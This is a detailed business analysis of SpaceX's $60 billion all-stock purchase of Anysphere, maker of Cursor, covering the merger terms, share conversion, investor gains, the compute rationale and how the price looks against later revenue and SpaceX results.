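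The market price was probably higher. Between the end of March and May 11, SpaceX bought back some Class A shares, which carry one vote each, at an average of $105.32. Tully gives the public offering price as $135. SpaceX would have needed about 570 million shares to pay $60 billion at $105.32, compared with 444 million at $135. The extra 125 million shares would have been worth about $17 billion at the offering price. The appraisal may have differed from the buyback price, but such appraisals tend to be cautious, so the saving could have been even larger.

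SpaceX may also have wanted to keep its listing simple. American securities rules can require a company to publish audited accounts of a large business it is buying (the merger agreement calls these "Rule 3-05 Financials"), and Anysphere's balance sheet for April 2026 was unaudited. A firm commitment in the spring to buy Anysphere might have delayed the listing.

Waiting also let SpaceX work with Anysphere for two months before deciding, and it meant Anysphere's shareholders would receive shares they could eventually sell on the stock market. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* notes that much of the merger agreement deals with the listing, including limits on when people could sell their shares. The negotiators clearly had the listing in mind from the start.

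### The merger agreement of June 16

SpaceX published the merger agreement in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a report that American companies file after important events. SpaceX had exercised the option shortly before signing. Anysphere's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, also dates the announcement of the exercise to June 16 in *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026).

SpaceX bought Anysphere through a subsidiary called X67 Inc., which merged into Anysphere and ceased to exist. Anysphere became wholly owned by SpaceX. Buyers often choose this structure because the acquired company remains the same legal entity, so most of its contracts with customers and suppliers can continue.

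However, control of Anysphere changed completely. The agreement required its directors and officers to resign, and X67's directors and officers took over their positions. These were legal offices, so resigning did not mean leaving the company.

The companies could sign so soon after the listing because they had done most of the work in April. The agreement's lists of exceptions and disclosures date from the day of the option, and SpaceX had examined Anysphere's documents by then.

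#### Shareholder approval

Anysphere's shareholders could hardly have stopped the merger. The deal needed approval from holders of a majority of the voting power, and Anysphere expected to deliver that approval in writing within 48 hours of signing. The company had been asking shareholders to promise their support since April.

A January 2026 voting agreement also contained a drag-along clause, which lets certain majorities make the other shareholders go along with a sale. Anysphere sought consent from the key shareholders who still worked for the company and from the investors who held preferred shares. Shareholders who still objected could ask a Delaware court to appraise their shares and order a payment in cash, unless they had given up that right.

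SpaceX's own shareholders did not need to vote.

#### The risk of losing model suppliers

Merger agreements usually let the buyer withdraw if the other company suffers serious harm, called a material adverse effect, before the closing. The definition in this agreement excludes harm that results from the announcement of the deal, including damage to relationships with "business or model partners".

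If Anthropic or OpenAI had stopped supplying Cursor because SpaceX was buying it, SpaceX would probably still have had to complete the purchase. The definition also excludes a failure to meet revenue forecasts, though SpaceX could have relied on the cause of the shortfall if no other exception covered it.

### How Anysphere shares became SpaceX shares

The agreement converts Anysphere's shares in three steps.

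1. Divide $60 billion by the number of Anysphere shares, counting every employee option and stock award as a share. This gives the value of one Anysphere share.
2. Divide that value by SpaceX's average share price. The result is the exchange ratio, the number of SpaceX shares for each Anysphere share.
3. Multiply each person's Anysphere shares by the exchange ratio.

The average in the second step is a volume-weighted average price over the seven trading days before the closing, which means days of heavier trading count for more. Using an average reduces the effect of an unusually high or low price on a single day and makes it harder for anyone to influence the result.

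Suppose Anysphere had 100 million shares, counting all the awards (an invented number to keep the arithmetic simple). Each share would be worth $600.

| SpaceX's average price | SpaceX shares for the whole company | SpaceX shares per Anysphere share |
|---|---|---|
| $105.32 | 570 million | 5.70 |
| $135 | 444 million | 4.44 |
| $200 | 300 million | 3.00 |

Someone with 1,000 Anysphere shares would receive $600,000 worth of SpaceX stock in every case. Anysphere's owners therefore had little reason to worry about SpaceX's share price until the seven-day period began. SpaceX's existing shareholders carried the risk, because SpaceX would have to issue more shares if its price fell, and the formula sets no limit on the number. After the closing, Anysphere's former owners held a fixed number of SpaceX shares and would gain or lose along with the other shareholders.

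Employee options needed an extra adjustment because their holders have to pay a set amount, the exercise price, to turn them into shares. With an Anysphere share worth $600, for example, an employee who immediately used an option to buy one for $60 would gain $540. At a SpaceX price of $135, the employee would instead receive options on 4.44 SpaceX shares, and the exercise price would fall from $60 to $13.50 per share. The gain would be $121.50 per share, still $540 in total.

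The first step treats this option as a full share, even though the employee still has to pay $60. The agreement also rules out raising the $60 billion to account for such payments. This slightly favors SpaceX because it spreads the same total over more shares.

The parties intended the merger to qualify as a tax-free reorganization, in which American shareholders generally owe no tax until they sell the new shares they receive.

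### Regulatory review and closing

The merger needed regulatory approval, and the agreement names the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act among the laws that might apply. The act requires companies planning a large merger to notify the American antitrust authorities and wait, usually 30 days, while the authorities decide whether to investigate. The agreement lets the companies extend its deadline twice in case of delays. It also mentions a "Regulatory Total Fee", presumably a payment to Anysphere if the authorities blocked the deal.

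The companies needed neither extension. Regulatory clearances came on schedule, according to Crowdfund Insider's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy* (2026), and the merger took effect 59 days after the signing. SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Platform* (2026) reports that the final procedures took place in the week of the closing. That fits the agreement, which required the companies to close within four business days of meeting the conditions, unless they agreed on another date.

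Anysphere became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX on Friday, August 14 (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). The average price covered the seven trading days from August 5 to August 13. Anysphere was still buying other companies, and The Next Web reports an acquisition on the day before the closing.

### How many shares SpaceX paid

*SpaceX完成收购Cursor* ("SpaceX completes its purchase of Cursor"), from the Chinese news site TMTPost, summarizes SpaceX's closing report and lists the shares and three kinds of employee awards. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give an employee a share later, usually after a certain period of work, and it vests when the employee has met the conditions.

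| Held before the merger | Received from SpaceX | Number | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anysphere shares | Class A shares | 389.3 million | $50.3 billion |
| Vested RSUs | Class A shares | 1.75 million | $0.2 billion |
| Unvested RSUs | SpaceX RSUs | 29.1 million | $3.8 billion |
| Options | SpaceX options | 44.4 million | $5.7 billion, before exercise prices |
| Total | | 464.5 million | $60 billion |

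Dividing $60 billion by all 464.5 million shares, including those covered by the awards, gives an average SpaceX share price of about $129, which is used for the values in the table. Dividing by only the 389 million shares gives about $154, which is too high because the $60 billion also covers the awards. On the $129 estimate, SpaceX's shares were about 4% below the $135 offering price when it bought Anysphere, so the purchase took about 20 million more shares than it would have at $135.

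The table also shows that Anysphere's shareholders received only about $50 billion of the $60 billion in SpaceX stock on August 14. Employees had to keep working to receive the shares promised by their unvested RSUs, and option holders still had to pay for theirs.

SpaceX kept the existing vesting schedules, so the sale did not generally turn unvested awards into shares immediately. Employees also received some protection in case they lost their jobs after the merger. If Anysphere had 700 employees, the unvested RSUs and options averaged about $13.5 million per employee before subtracting the options' exercise prices. The actual amounts must have varied widely, and former employees may hold some of the options.

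Before the signing, some employees also entered into "revest agreements" with SpaceX and Anysphere, which put new conditions on shares they already owned. Benzinga explains that companies commonly use these agreements to keep important staff after an acquisition, by making people's shares depend on their staying. They may have mattered to SpaceX as much as anything else in the deal, because Anysphere's employees could easily find work at Anthropic or OpenAI.

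### Who gained

Early investors gained the most relative to what they paid. The table below uses the share of Anysphere that investors bought in each funding round, reduced for dilution in later rounds.

| Round | Invested | Worth at $60 billion | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A (August 2024) | $60 million | $7.2 billion | 120 |
| Series B (January 2025) | $105 million | $2.1 billion | 20 |
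| Series C (June 2025) | $900 million | $5.0 billion | 5.6 |
| Series D (November 2025) | $2.3 billion | $4.7 billion | 2.0 |

These are upper estimates, because they don't account for the shares Anysphere granted to employees. Even so, investors who invested nine months before the closing roughly doubled their money. Andreessen Horowitz's 10% came to about $6 billion.

The founders' gains are harder to determine because two widely repeated figures seem to conflict. Fortune has reported that each founder owned about 4.5% of Anysphere, which would be worth $2.7 billion at the $60 billion sale price. Forbes has estimated Truell's fortune at $1.3 billion, less than half as much.

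The estimates most likely differ because they use different valuations of the company. A 4.5% stake was worth $1.32 billion at the Series D valuation of $29.3 billion, almost exactly the Forbes figure. If so, Forbes valued Truell's shares at the November 2025 price, and the sale doubled their value. At 4.5% each, the four founders together would have received about $10.8 billion in SpaceX stock.

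That includes Lunnemark, if he kept his full stake after leaving in October 2025. The revest agreements covered people who worked for Anysphere, so he may have been the only founder whose shares did not depend on staying. If Truell, Asif and Sanger signed the agreements, they could lose some of their shares by leaving early.

The deal reduced existing shareholders' stake in SpaceX. The company had about 12.5 billion shares at the end of March and planned to sell another 556 million in its public offering. The shares and awards for Anysphere come to about 3.4% of the enlarged total, close to the 3.5% that Tully had expected. The shares issued for Anysphere carried only about 0.6% of the votes because they were Class A shares, while Musk held most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each.

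Most of the sellers could not cash out right away. SpaceX issued the shares without registering them for public sale, and American rules normally require holders of such shares to wait six months before selling them on the stock market. Unless SpaceX registered the shares sooner, the wait would last until February 2027. The merger agreement also includes a standard form for a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a certain time after a listing. The deal was worth $60 billion on the day it closed, but the amount the sellers receive will depend on SpaceX's share price when they can sell.

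## What reasons did Michael Truell give for joining forces with SpaceX?

Truell said Anysphere was joining forces with SpaceX because it wanted to train a bigger Composer and SpaceX could help. He has said little else in public about the sale. His posts on the April partnership and the June merger total 41 words, and he doesn't explain in either why Anysphere should give up its independence. The fuller explanation, a shortage of compute, is in posts signed by the Cursor team.

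The shortage was real, but Anysphere could have rented some chips without agreeing to a sale. Only weeks later, SpaceX began leasing Colossus capacity to Anthropic for money alone. Anysphere could not, however, have kept paying for chips on Anthropic's scale.

### From "a big bet" to "joining forces"

Truell used to tell his staff that he wanted Cursor to become a generational company, meaning one that still matters decades later. A former employee quoted in *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell* recalls him dismissing talk of an acquisition: "It's a big risk, or a big bet, that we're making." The remark is secondhand and undated, but he seems to have meant that staying independent was the bet. Ali Partovi, an early investor, also thought Truell's ambition and self-confidence pushed him toward independence, though Partovi had no inside knowledge of the deal.

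On April 21, 2026, Truell posted on X: "Excited to partner with the SpaceX team to scale up Composer." He called the partnership a step toward building "the best place to code with AI". He did not mention that SpaceX now had the right to buy his company, which SpaceX announced the same day. The news surprised many employees, according to Goel and Rollet.

Anysphere said on the Cursor blog that day that it had wanted to push its training much further but was "bottlenecked by compute", and that it would now use Colossus. It also said that every increase in compute so far had made Composer meaningfully more capable. In May, when it announced Composer 2.5, Anysphere said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, according to PulseAugur's *Completely New Cursor Model with SpaceX Coming Soon*.

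Truell's post on the June 16 merger agreement was even shorter than his first. He wrote, "Excited to be joining forces with SpaceX to build useful AI," and "Lots to do together", The National reports. He didn't mention Composer or coding, which he had written about in April. SpaceX had spoken in April of building "the world's most useful models", so Truell may have been adopting his buyer's aims, but the shared word "useful" is weak evidence of that.

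Truell came closest to explaining what the larger models were for in the Compile keynote, published on June 22. He wanted to reach a point where "working with agents is really like working with a colleague". Programmers would "hand off whole projects", leave the agents to work for days and get back finished, tested software. Lake reports that the model then in training used 10 to 20 times as much compute as Anysphere had ever used.

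Truell did not publicly blame Anthropic for the sale. In an interview quoted by Goel and Rollet, he called Anysphere's relationship with Anthropic a "deep partnership" and said the company was grateful for it.

When the sale closed on August 14, the Cursor team again made the announcement, not Truell personally. The team promised customers "more capable models at lower cost" and described Cursor as "one place where that intelligence becomes useful", which implies that SpaceX would use the models in other products too.

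Two weeks later, OpenAI ended its agreement to supply Cursor. According to Simplify, Truell responded that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI objected that token use is a poor measure of revenue or value. Truell was playing down a drawback of belonging to SpaceX and gave no new reason for joining it.

### What SpaceX said it wanted

SpaceX was more open about what each company would contribute. In its April 21 statement, quoted by Moneywise, it said it aimed to build "the world's best coding and knowledge work AI". Cursor would bring its product and its "distribution to expert software engineers", and SpaceX would bring Colossus, which it described as having the power of a million Nvidia H100 chips. On June 16 SpaceX added that the two companies had been training a model together for months and that it wanted to "advance our frontier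 AI capabilities".

According to Tech Newsday's *SpaceX partners with Cursor to expand AI coding efforts*, Musk had already admitted that Grok "is currently behind in coding". He later posted that recent versions of Grok had improved significantly after training on "a lot" of Cursor data. SpaceX therefore had a use for Anysphere's customers and data as well as its researchers.

### Kevin Kwok's case for the deal

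Two days after the April announcement, Kevin Kwok published an essay on his blog, kwokchain, arguing that each company had what the other lacked. He wrote that a leading AI lab needs both a strong model and a successful product. The developer trains the model to work inside the product's harness, which makes up for what the model can't do yet, and then trains the next model to do those things without help. Kwok thought Anthropic had discovered this with Claude Code and that every other lab was trying to catch up.

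Anysphere had a popular product and a team that knew how to build coding models, but not enough compute to compete with the best labs. xAI had the compute, but it had lost its research leaders and had little data from programmers. Kwok suspected that xAI's compute was cheap partly because nobody was using it.

Tunguz, an investor, made a similar case on his blog. He wrote that success in coding agents takes compute, models and distribution, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had all three. Cursor had distribution, while xAI had compute and a model, Grok, whose popularity had collapsed earlier in the year.

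Kwok also explained why the companies didn't choose a looser partnership. SpaceX and Anysphere could have stayed separate and shared the rights to a coding model, much as Facebook had paid to license technology from Midjourney, which makes image-generating models. But Kwok expected Grok and Cursor to become very similar products, so the partners would soon have been competing for the same customers. Once the agreement ended, both would have kept the model, but SpaceX would have had no claim to Cursor or to what Anysphere learned from its users.

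Kwok was an outsider and cites nothing from the negotiations, but his account is consistent with both companies' statements. It also fits xAI's attempt to get Anysphere's expertise by hiring two of its engineers, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, a month before the deal.

### Does the compute argument hold up?

Truell never set out the whole argument in public. Put together from his posts, the company's and a talk by Lee Robinson, it goes roughly like this:

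1. Better coding models need more compute for training.
2. SpaceX has the compute.
3. Better models make Cursor a better product.
4. People's use of Cursor produces data for training the next model.

#### Do better models need more compute?

Anysphere's own results support this, though less strongly than the company suggested in its April post. The twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 added only 6.2 points on CursorBench, or fewer than five points per tenfold increase if the gains were steady. Composer 2 gained more, but it also had an extra training stage, which changed the method as well as the amount of compute, so the two effects are hard to separate.

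Anysphere had also managed with less compute by specializing its models in programming, but that approach had limits. AI Engineer's (2026) notes on Robinson's talk link the remaining weaknesses in Composer 2.5's behavior to the plan to train a bigger model from scratch on both coding and other data. The bigger model was still a goal, so the talk is evidence of what Anysphere believed but doesn't show what more compute would achieve.

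xAI's own record shows that compute isn't enough. It spent $13 billion on chips and data centers in 2025, and PitchBook (2026) still saw "no clear path to competitive parity" with the leading laboratories. Kwok would say that this is exactly why SpaceX needed Anysphere. But it also means that Anysphere was right to value its own methods and data, and that a larger fleet of chips did not guarantee a better Composer.

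#### Did SpaceX have chips to spare?

Asplund counts more than 700,000 GPUs in SpaceX's Colossus clusters. That is consistent with the company's figure of a million "H100 equivalents", because a newer chip can do the work of several H100s.

But SpaceX was renting many of them out. In May 2026, a month after the partnership began, it leased capacity in Colossus and Colossus II to Anthropic. Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's prospectus: Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months. At the full rate, that is $15 billion a year. Google also had a lease, and SpaceX was using Colossus II to train Grok 5.

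The partnership didn't give Anysphere exclusive access to Colossus. Anthropic, whose Claude Code was the main reason Anysphere needed its own models, got capacity in the same data centers. SpaceX also couldn't rent out any chips it set aside for Composer. Fortune (2026) notes that SpaceX can switch hardware between outside customers and its own models, and that renting it out lets its AI business make money even if Grok never catches up.

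After the merger, Anysphere had an advantage over a tenant like Anthropic. Either side can end Anthropic's lease with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take that capacity back fairly quickly if it wanted more for its own models, which now included Anysphere's.

#### Would better models improve Cursor?

Cursor's users already had very good models. Buteau's *Lessons from Michael Truell* quotes Truell describing Cursor as "the pane of glass that the knowledge worker lives in". Programmers could use Claude or GPT in Cursor as easily as Composer, so a somewhat better Composer would make little difference to someone who gave the hard problems to Claude anyway. Anysphere would have had to beat its suppliers' best models, or offer similar quality at a much lower price.

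The second of these was more realistic, and it suited the agents that Truell described at Compile. An agent that works for days makes a huge number of model calls, and at Claude's prices many customers could not afford to give it whole projects. A cheaper model would improve the product for them even if it were no smarter. Robinson said in his talk that agents now brought in the vast majority of Cursor's revenue, so lower model costs would affect most of the business.

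#### Does using Cursor produce useful data?

This part of the argument has the most support. Anysphere already used such data to train both Tab and Composer, and Musk's remark about Grok suggests that it was also useful for another company's model. According to Lake, Cursor was producing about 150 million lines of code a day for businesses, but that figure doesn't show how much of the code Anysphere could use for training.

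But Anysphere had all this data before it met SpaceX, so the data explains why SpaceX would buy the company much better than it explains why Anysphere would sell. Anysphere needed the deal only if it could not get enough chips to use the data by itself.

### Why not rent chips, or raise $2 billion?

Kwok thought a simple compute deal "could never work". He reasoned that Musk mainly wanted a leading coding agent, so it would make no sense for him to help Anysphere build one in return for only rent. This was a reasonable guess in April, but SpaceX's later deals are evidence against it. SpaceX leased Colossus capacity to Anthropic, which already had the leading coding agent, and received money but no model in return.

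A startup didn't have to give SpaceX an option to buy it in order to use SpaceX's chips. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that under a June deal, the Nvidia-backed startup Reflection would pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 for chips in Colossus 2. Anysphere had reportedly rented compute from xAI before the April agreement.

In April, Anysphere's alternative to a deal with SpaceX was a planned $2 billion funding round, which would have added to its $2.7 billion in cash. The table shows how long that money would have lasted if Anysphere had spent it only on a lease.

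| Size of lease | Monthly fee | $2 billion lasts | $4.7 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Reflection's | $150 million | 13 months | 31 months |
| Like Anthropic's | $1.25 billion | 1.6 months | 3.8 months |

Anysphere's sales could not have added much, because its gross margin had only just turned positive. It could have afforded a lease like Reflection's for a year or two, probably long enough to train a much larger Composer, but it could not have kept up with Anthropic, which was paying more than eight times as much for this one lease. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* puts SpaceX's investment in AI infrastructure at $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so $2 billion would have covered about 23 days of it.

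Whether $2 billion was enough therefore depends on what Truell wanted. The money would have paid for better budget models and perhaps a healthy, independent business. Kwok thought Truell's company wanted more. He wrote that it "might not prefer to be acquired" but cared about becoming "a true top lab", which he considered unlikely if it stayed fully independent.

By granting the option, Anysphere also got much better terms than a tenant would have had. The two companies signed the compute agreement and the option on the same day, which suggests that SpaceX offered them as a package. Reflection has to pay SpaceX every month, whereas Anysphere got access to the chips and would have received $10 billion if SpaceX had decided not to buy it. SpaceX would hardly have promised an ordinary customer that much, so Anysphere probably gave it the right to buy the company in return. After granting that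 right, Anysphere could no longer take the compute and refuse the sale.

### Motives that neither side stated

Truell never gave the price as a reason, and founders rarely do. But SpaceX offered about twice Anysphere's November valuation, which would have been hard to turn down.

Anysphere also had reason to worry about waiting to sell. Its revenue was growing quickly, but Claude Code and Codex had overtaken it, and Kwok remarked that people wondered whether it was among "the walking dead". If Truell shared that worry, he may have preferred to sell while sales were still strong. His January emergency meeting suggests that he did share it, although he presented it to employees as a reason to build a model rather than to sell.

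SpaceX also had a financial motive, because its high share price let it buy Anysphere by giving up a smaller stake in itself. The investor Bill Ackman wrote that the purchase "costs materially less in dilution because of SpaceX's high valuation", according to Reuters' *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals*. Kwok had made the same point in April, when SpaceX hoped to list at about twice its valuation at the time. If it did, paying $60 billion after the listing would take about the same share of the company as paying $30 billion before it.

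Fear of losing a supplier probably also played a part. Anthropic had cut off Windsurf while Windsurf was discussing a sale to OpenAI, and Goel and Rollet report that Anysphere's executives were already very worried about depending on Anthropic. A buyer with its own models and chips offered some protection if Anthropic cut off Cursor too. But selling to Musk also risked losing other suppliers. When OpenAI cut Cursor off in August, it cited a lack of trust in his companies.

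## Was $60 billion a sound price, and what have the months since shown?

$60 billion was a high but defensible price on the evidence available in June 2026. It was about 20 times Anysphere's annualized revenue, near the bottom of the range of multiples investors had paid in earlier rounds. Revenue has kept growing since, and Cursor brought in $608 million in its first seven weeks under SpaceX.

The case for the deal is weaker when it comes to AI models. In November Musk still rated Grok below Anthropic's best model. SpaceX also nearly lost OpenAI as a supplier, but in December OpenAI called off the cutoff before it took effect.

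### Thirty, twenty or fifteen times revenue

Fast-growing software companies often have no profit, so buyers compare their prices as multiples of annualized revenue. At a multiple of 20, the buyer pays $20 for every $1 of yearly sales.

The April option fixed Anysphere's price while its sales kept rising, so the ratio of price to revenue fell from month to month. In its April 23 note, PitchBook calculated a multiple of 30 from annualized revenue of $2 billion and called it "rich but not irrational" for a tool that was selling well to large companies. By the time SpaceX signed the merger agreement on June 16, Bloomberg had reported annualized revenue of $3 billion and Forbes had reported $4 billion.

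| Date | Event | Value of Anysphere | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Series B | $2.5 billion | $100 million | 25 |
| June 2025 | Series C | $9.9 billion | $500 million | 20 |
| November 2025 | Series D | $29.3 billion | $1 billion | 29 |
| April 2026 | Planned round | $50 billion | $2 billion | 25 |
| April 2026 | SpaceX's option | $60 billion | $2 billion | 30 |
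| June 2026 | Merger agreement | $60 billion | $3 billion (Bloomberg) | 20 |
| June 2026 | Merger agreement | $60 billion | $4 billion (Forbes) | 15 |

In April SpaceX agreed to pay a slightly higher multiple of revenue than any earlier investor in Anysphere had. Two months later, the $60 billion price looked cheap compared with what those investors had paid. At their multiples of 20 to 29, revenue of $3 billion would have valued the company at $59 billion to $88 billion.

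This comparison is a bit circular, though. Venture capital firms set the earlier multiples during a boom in AI investment, so a buyer who relies on those multiples repeats any mistake the firms made.

The price can be compared with those of two earlier software deals. In December 2020 Salesforce agreed to pay about $27.7 billion for Slack, the workplace messaging service, or roughly 30 times its annualized revenue. In September 2022 Adobe agreed to pay about $20 billion for Figma, a design software company, or about 50 times the $400 million in annualized revenue that Figma expected to reach by the end of that year. Adobe and Figma abandoned their deal in December 2023 because European and British regulators opposed it.

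So SpaceX paid a lower multiple than either buyer had agreed to, for a company growing much faster. Slack's revenue was rising by about 40% a year and Figma's was roughly doubling, while Anysphere's had tripled in six months. By price, however, Simply Wall St's *SpaceX (SPCX) Takes Over A $60 Billion Coding Startup* (2026) ranks the purchase as the second-largest acquisition of a venture-backed company on record.

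### What was left after paying for the models

Slack and Figma kept most of what their customers paid. Figma's gross margin was about 90%, and Slack's was slightly lower. Anysphere's was minus 23% in the quarter ending in January and barely above zero in April. A revenue multiple doesn't reflect this difference, because revenue includes the money Anysphere passes on to Anthropic.

The table below compares the price with gross profit instead, using annualized revenue of $3 billion. The margins are only examples.

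| Gross margin | Gross profit per year | $60 billion as a multiple of gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $150 million | 400 |
| 25% | $750 million | 80 |
| 50% | $1.5 billion | 40 |
| 75% | $2.25 billion | 27 |

Adobe's offer for Figma was about 56 times Figma's gross profit. Anysphere would have needed a gross margin of about 36% for SpaceX's price to be no higher a multiple, and its margin in April was far below that.

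SpaceX was therefore betting on better margins as well as growth. It could improve them by replacing some of what Anysphere bought with its own models and chips. But it can't also rent Anthropic or Google the chips that serve Cursor's users, so it saves less than the drop in supplier bills.

All this was roughly known in June, because The Information had reported the margins and Bloomberg the revenue. Nobody outside the two companies could tell how quickly the margin was improving, which mattered about as much as the growth rate at this price.

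### $608 million in 48 days

Cursor contributed $608 million to SpaceX's revenue between August 14 and the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report on the renaming of Cursor. The report draws on SpaceX's filings with the American securities regulator. The contribution averages $12.7 million a day, and at that rate Cursor would bring in about $4.6 billion a year. The $60 billion price was 13 times that annual figure.

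This is much better evidence than the spring figures, which came from unnamed sources and covered single months. Annualized revenue of $3 billion to $4 billion would have produced only about $400 million to $530 million in 48 days. Evidently, either the spring figures were not inflated or growth soon made up the difference.

Growth has slowed, though it is hard to tell by how much:

- If Bloomberg's $3 billion was for April, revenue grew by about 10% a month until early September.
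- If Forbes's $4 billion was for May, growth was only about 4% a month.

Both rates are well below the 22% or so of early spring, but they have very different consequences for the price. Suppose a mature Anysphere would be worth 20 times its annual profit and could eventually keep 20% of its revenue as profit. It would then need $15 billion in annual revenue to be worth $60 billion, a little more than three times its annualized revenue in September. It would get there in about a year if it grew 10% a month, and in about two and a half years at 4%.

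This example assumes a generous profit margin. The $608 million is revenue, so it doesn't show what Anysphere spent serving its customers or whether its margin has improved since April.

Revenue for the 48 days is some evidence of whether customers left. OpenAI announced its planned withdrawal on August 28, two weeks after the closing, so most of the period followed the announcement. A rush to cancel would probably have left revenue lower. But large companies usually sign for a year, and those that had decided to leave would still have been paying in September.

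Before the purchase closed, SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said that cloud contracts and the Cursor deal had brought a target of $100 billion in annualized revenue by December within reach (Fortune, 2026). Cursor can't have contributed much to that, since its $4.6 billion is less than 5% of the target.

### Was SpaceX admitting that xAI was behind?

In an April note, PitchBook analyst Franco Granda objected that the deal amounted to an admission that xAI was behind, distracted from SpaceX's core business, and threatened Cursor's model neutrality. He wrote the note two days after the announcement, when Cursor's annualized revenue was still thought to be $2 billion and there was no joint model to judge.

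Granda reasoned that if xAI's models had been competitive, SpaceX would not have needed to offer an outside team at least $10 billion to train coding models on SpaceX's chips. xAI's computing capacity and live feed of posts from X were unusual assets, but they had not been enough to make its models competitive. Several of xAI's founders had recently left, and the company was being reorganized while Anthropic and OpenAI released new features at a record pace.

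Supporters of the deal mostly agreed with this. Kevin Kwok's essay started from the premise that xAI had chips but no good coding product, and Musk himself had said that Grok was behind in coding. Buying a team that is ahead may be sensible for a company that knows it is behind. Whether the price was sound depends on whether Anysphere could close the gap.

PitchBook expected SpaceX to buy Anysphere only if their joint training produced a model that could rival Codex and Claude Code, and otherwise to pay the $10 billion and not buy the company. Its note even treated the gap between SpaceX's price and the valuation in the planned funding round, also $10 billion, as a premium for knowing that the training had worked.

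SpaceX signed the merger agreement eight weeks after the option, before the July release of Grok 4.5, the first Grok model the companies built together. SpaceX may have seen promising results in private. But because walking away would have cost $10 billion, it had good reason to buy even if the results were mediocre.

*OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5 when the sale closed. Grok 4.6 followed on August 12, two days before the closing. Cursor's blog announcement called it "an early look at what we can now build together". The announcement included no test scores or prices, so it is better read as a statement of intent than as evidence of what the partnership had achieved.

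In April, Truell described the partnership as a way "to scale up Composer", but the models the companies presented as joint work in July and August were called Grok.

Musk gave the most telling evidence of their quality. In November he said that Grok 4.8, which SpaceX had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK. He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. The admission deserves more weight than the prediction because chief executives rarely criticize a product they are about to launch.

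Seven months after the option, the gap PitchBook described was still there. Musk's remark doesn't show how wide it was, or whether it would have been wider without Anysphere. He had earlier credited training on "a lot" of Cursor data with a significant improvement in Grok, but the data's effect is hard to separate from that of more compute and other training changes.

A model can also help pay for Anysphere without being the best. Composer had already improved the company's margin while trailing the leading models. If Grok is good enough for routine programming, SpaceX can keep money that would otherwise go to suppliers. But to win over customers who give their hardest problems to Claude, SpaceX needs a model that is at least as good.

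### Rockets, satellites and a coding tool

PitchBook valued SpaceX's core business, rockets and satellite internet, at around $1.5 trillion. The rumored valuation for the stock market listing was $2 trillion, or 125 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $16 billion. Granda called the $500 billion difference a "narrative premium" that rested mainly on the story investors were hearing about AI.

He thought xAI was a poor foundation for it. He estimated that xAI was losing about $44 for every $100 of revenue, before interest, taxes and the declining value of its equipment. The Information had reported that xAI did not expect to make a profit until at least 2029. Granda asked how much more money xAI would need to catch up, and whether SpaceX would do better to spend that money on Starship, its largest rocket, and Starlink.

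This was a fairly weak argument against buying Anysphere in particular, even in June. SpaceX was paying in shares, so existing shareholders gave up about 3.4% of the company, but the purchase took almost no cash away from rockets or satellites. The data centers used much more cash. In the second quarter, before SpaceX owned Anysphere, the AI business spent $15.8 billion on facilities and equipment, compared with $1.17 billion for the rocket business, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026).

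The next quarter's results, which Gerut reported in October, were good for SpaceX as a whole.

| Part of SpaceX | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $7.56 billion | 52% |
| Connectivity, mostly Starlink | $5.25 billion | 36% |
| Space | $1.77 billion | 12% |

SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, after a loss of $143 million in the second quarter. AI had become its largest source of revenue, which seems to answer PitchBook.

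But most of that revenue was unrelated to Anysphere. Anthropic's lease brings in $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate, about half of the AI total, while Cursor's $608 million was 8% of it. Connectivity earned $2.37 billion of the operating profit, so most of the profit still came from Starlink. SpaceX did well that quarter by leasing out data centers, and it could have done nearly as well without buying Anysphere.

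Starlink shows little sign of having suffered. It added 1.6 million consumer subscribers, fewer than the 2.29 million analysts had expected, but nothing links the shortfall to Anysphere. Connectivity revenue rose 69% from a year earlier and beat expectations.

Granda's worry about the cost of catching up has held up better. SpaceX's capital spending reached $19.6 billion in the third quarter, and analysts expect it to nearly triple, from about $70 billion this year to $197.4 billion in 2028. The 2028 figure is more than three times the price of Anysphere, and SpaceX will have to pay it in cash rather than shares.

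#### What happened to the share price

SpaceX's shares fell 14% in August after its second-quarter results because of this heavy investment in AI infrastructure, according to S&P Global (2026). SpaceX has about 13 billion shares, so if they were trading near the $135 public offering price, the fall erased more than $200 billion in market value, several times what Anysphere cost. Analysts meanwhile raised their forecasts of SpaceX's 2026 AI revenue by 25% and of its AI capital spending by 39%.

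The timing was unlucky for SpaceX's existing shareholders, because the seven trading days used to set the exchange ratio for Anysphere's shares began on August 5, the day after SpaceX published the results.

The shares had recovered by the autumn. On October 19 Musk said he planned to offer one SpaceX share to every child in America. Gerut values the gift at about $10.5 billion for 72 million children, which implies a share price of about $146, some 13% above the average price of roughly $129 used in the Anysphere deal. At $146, the shares and employee awards SpaceX gave in that deal would be worth about $68 billion, before subtracting the options' exercise prices.

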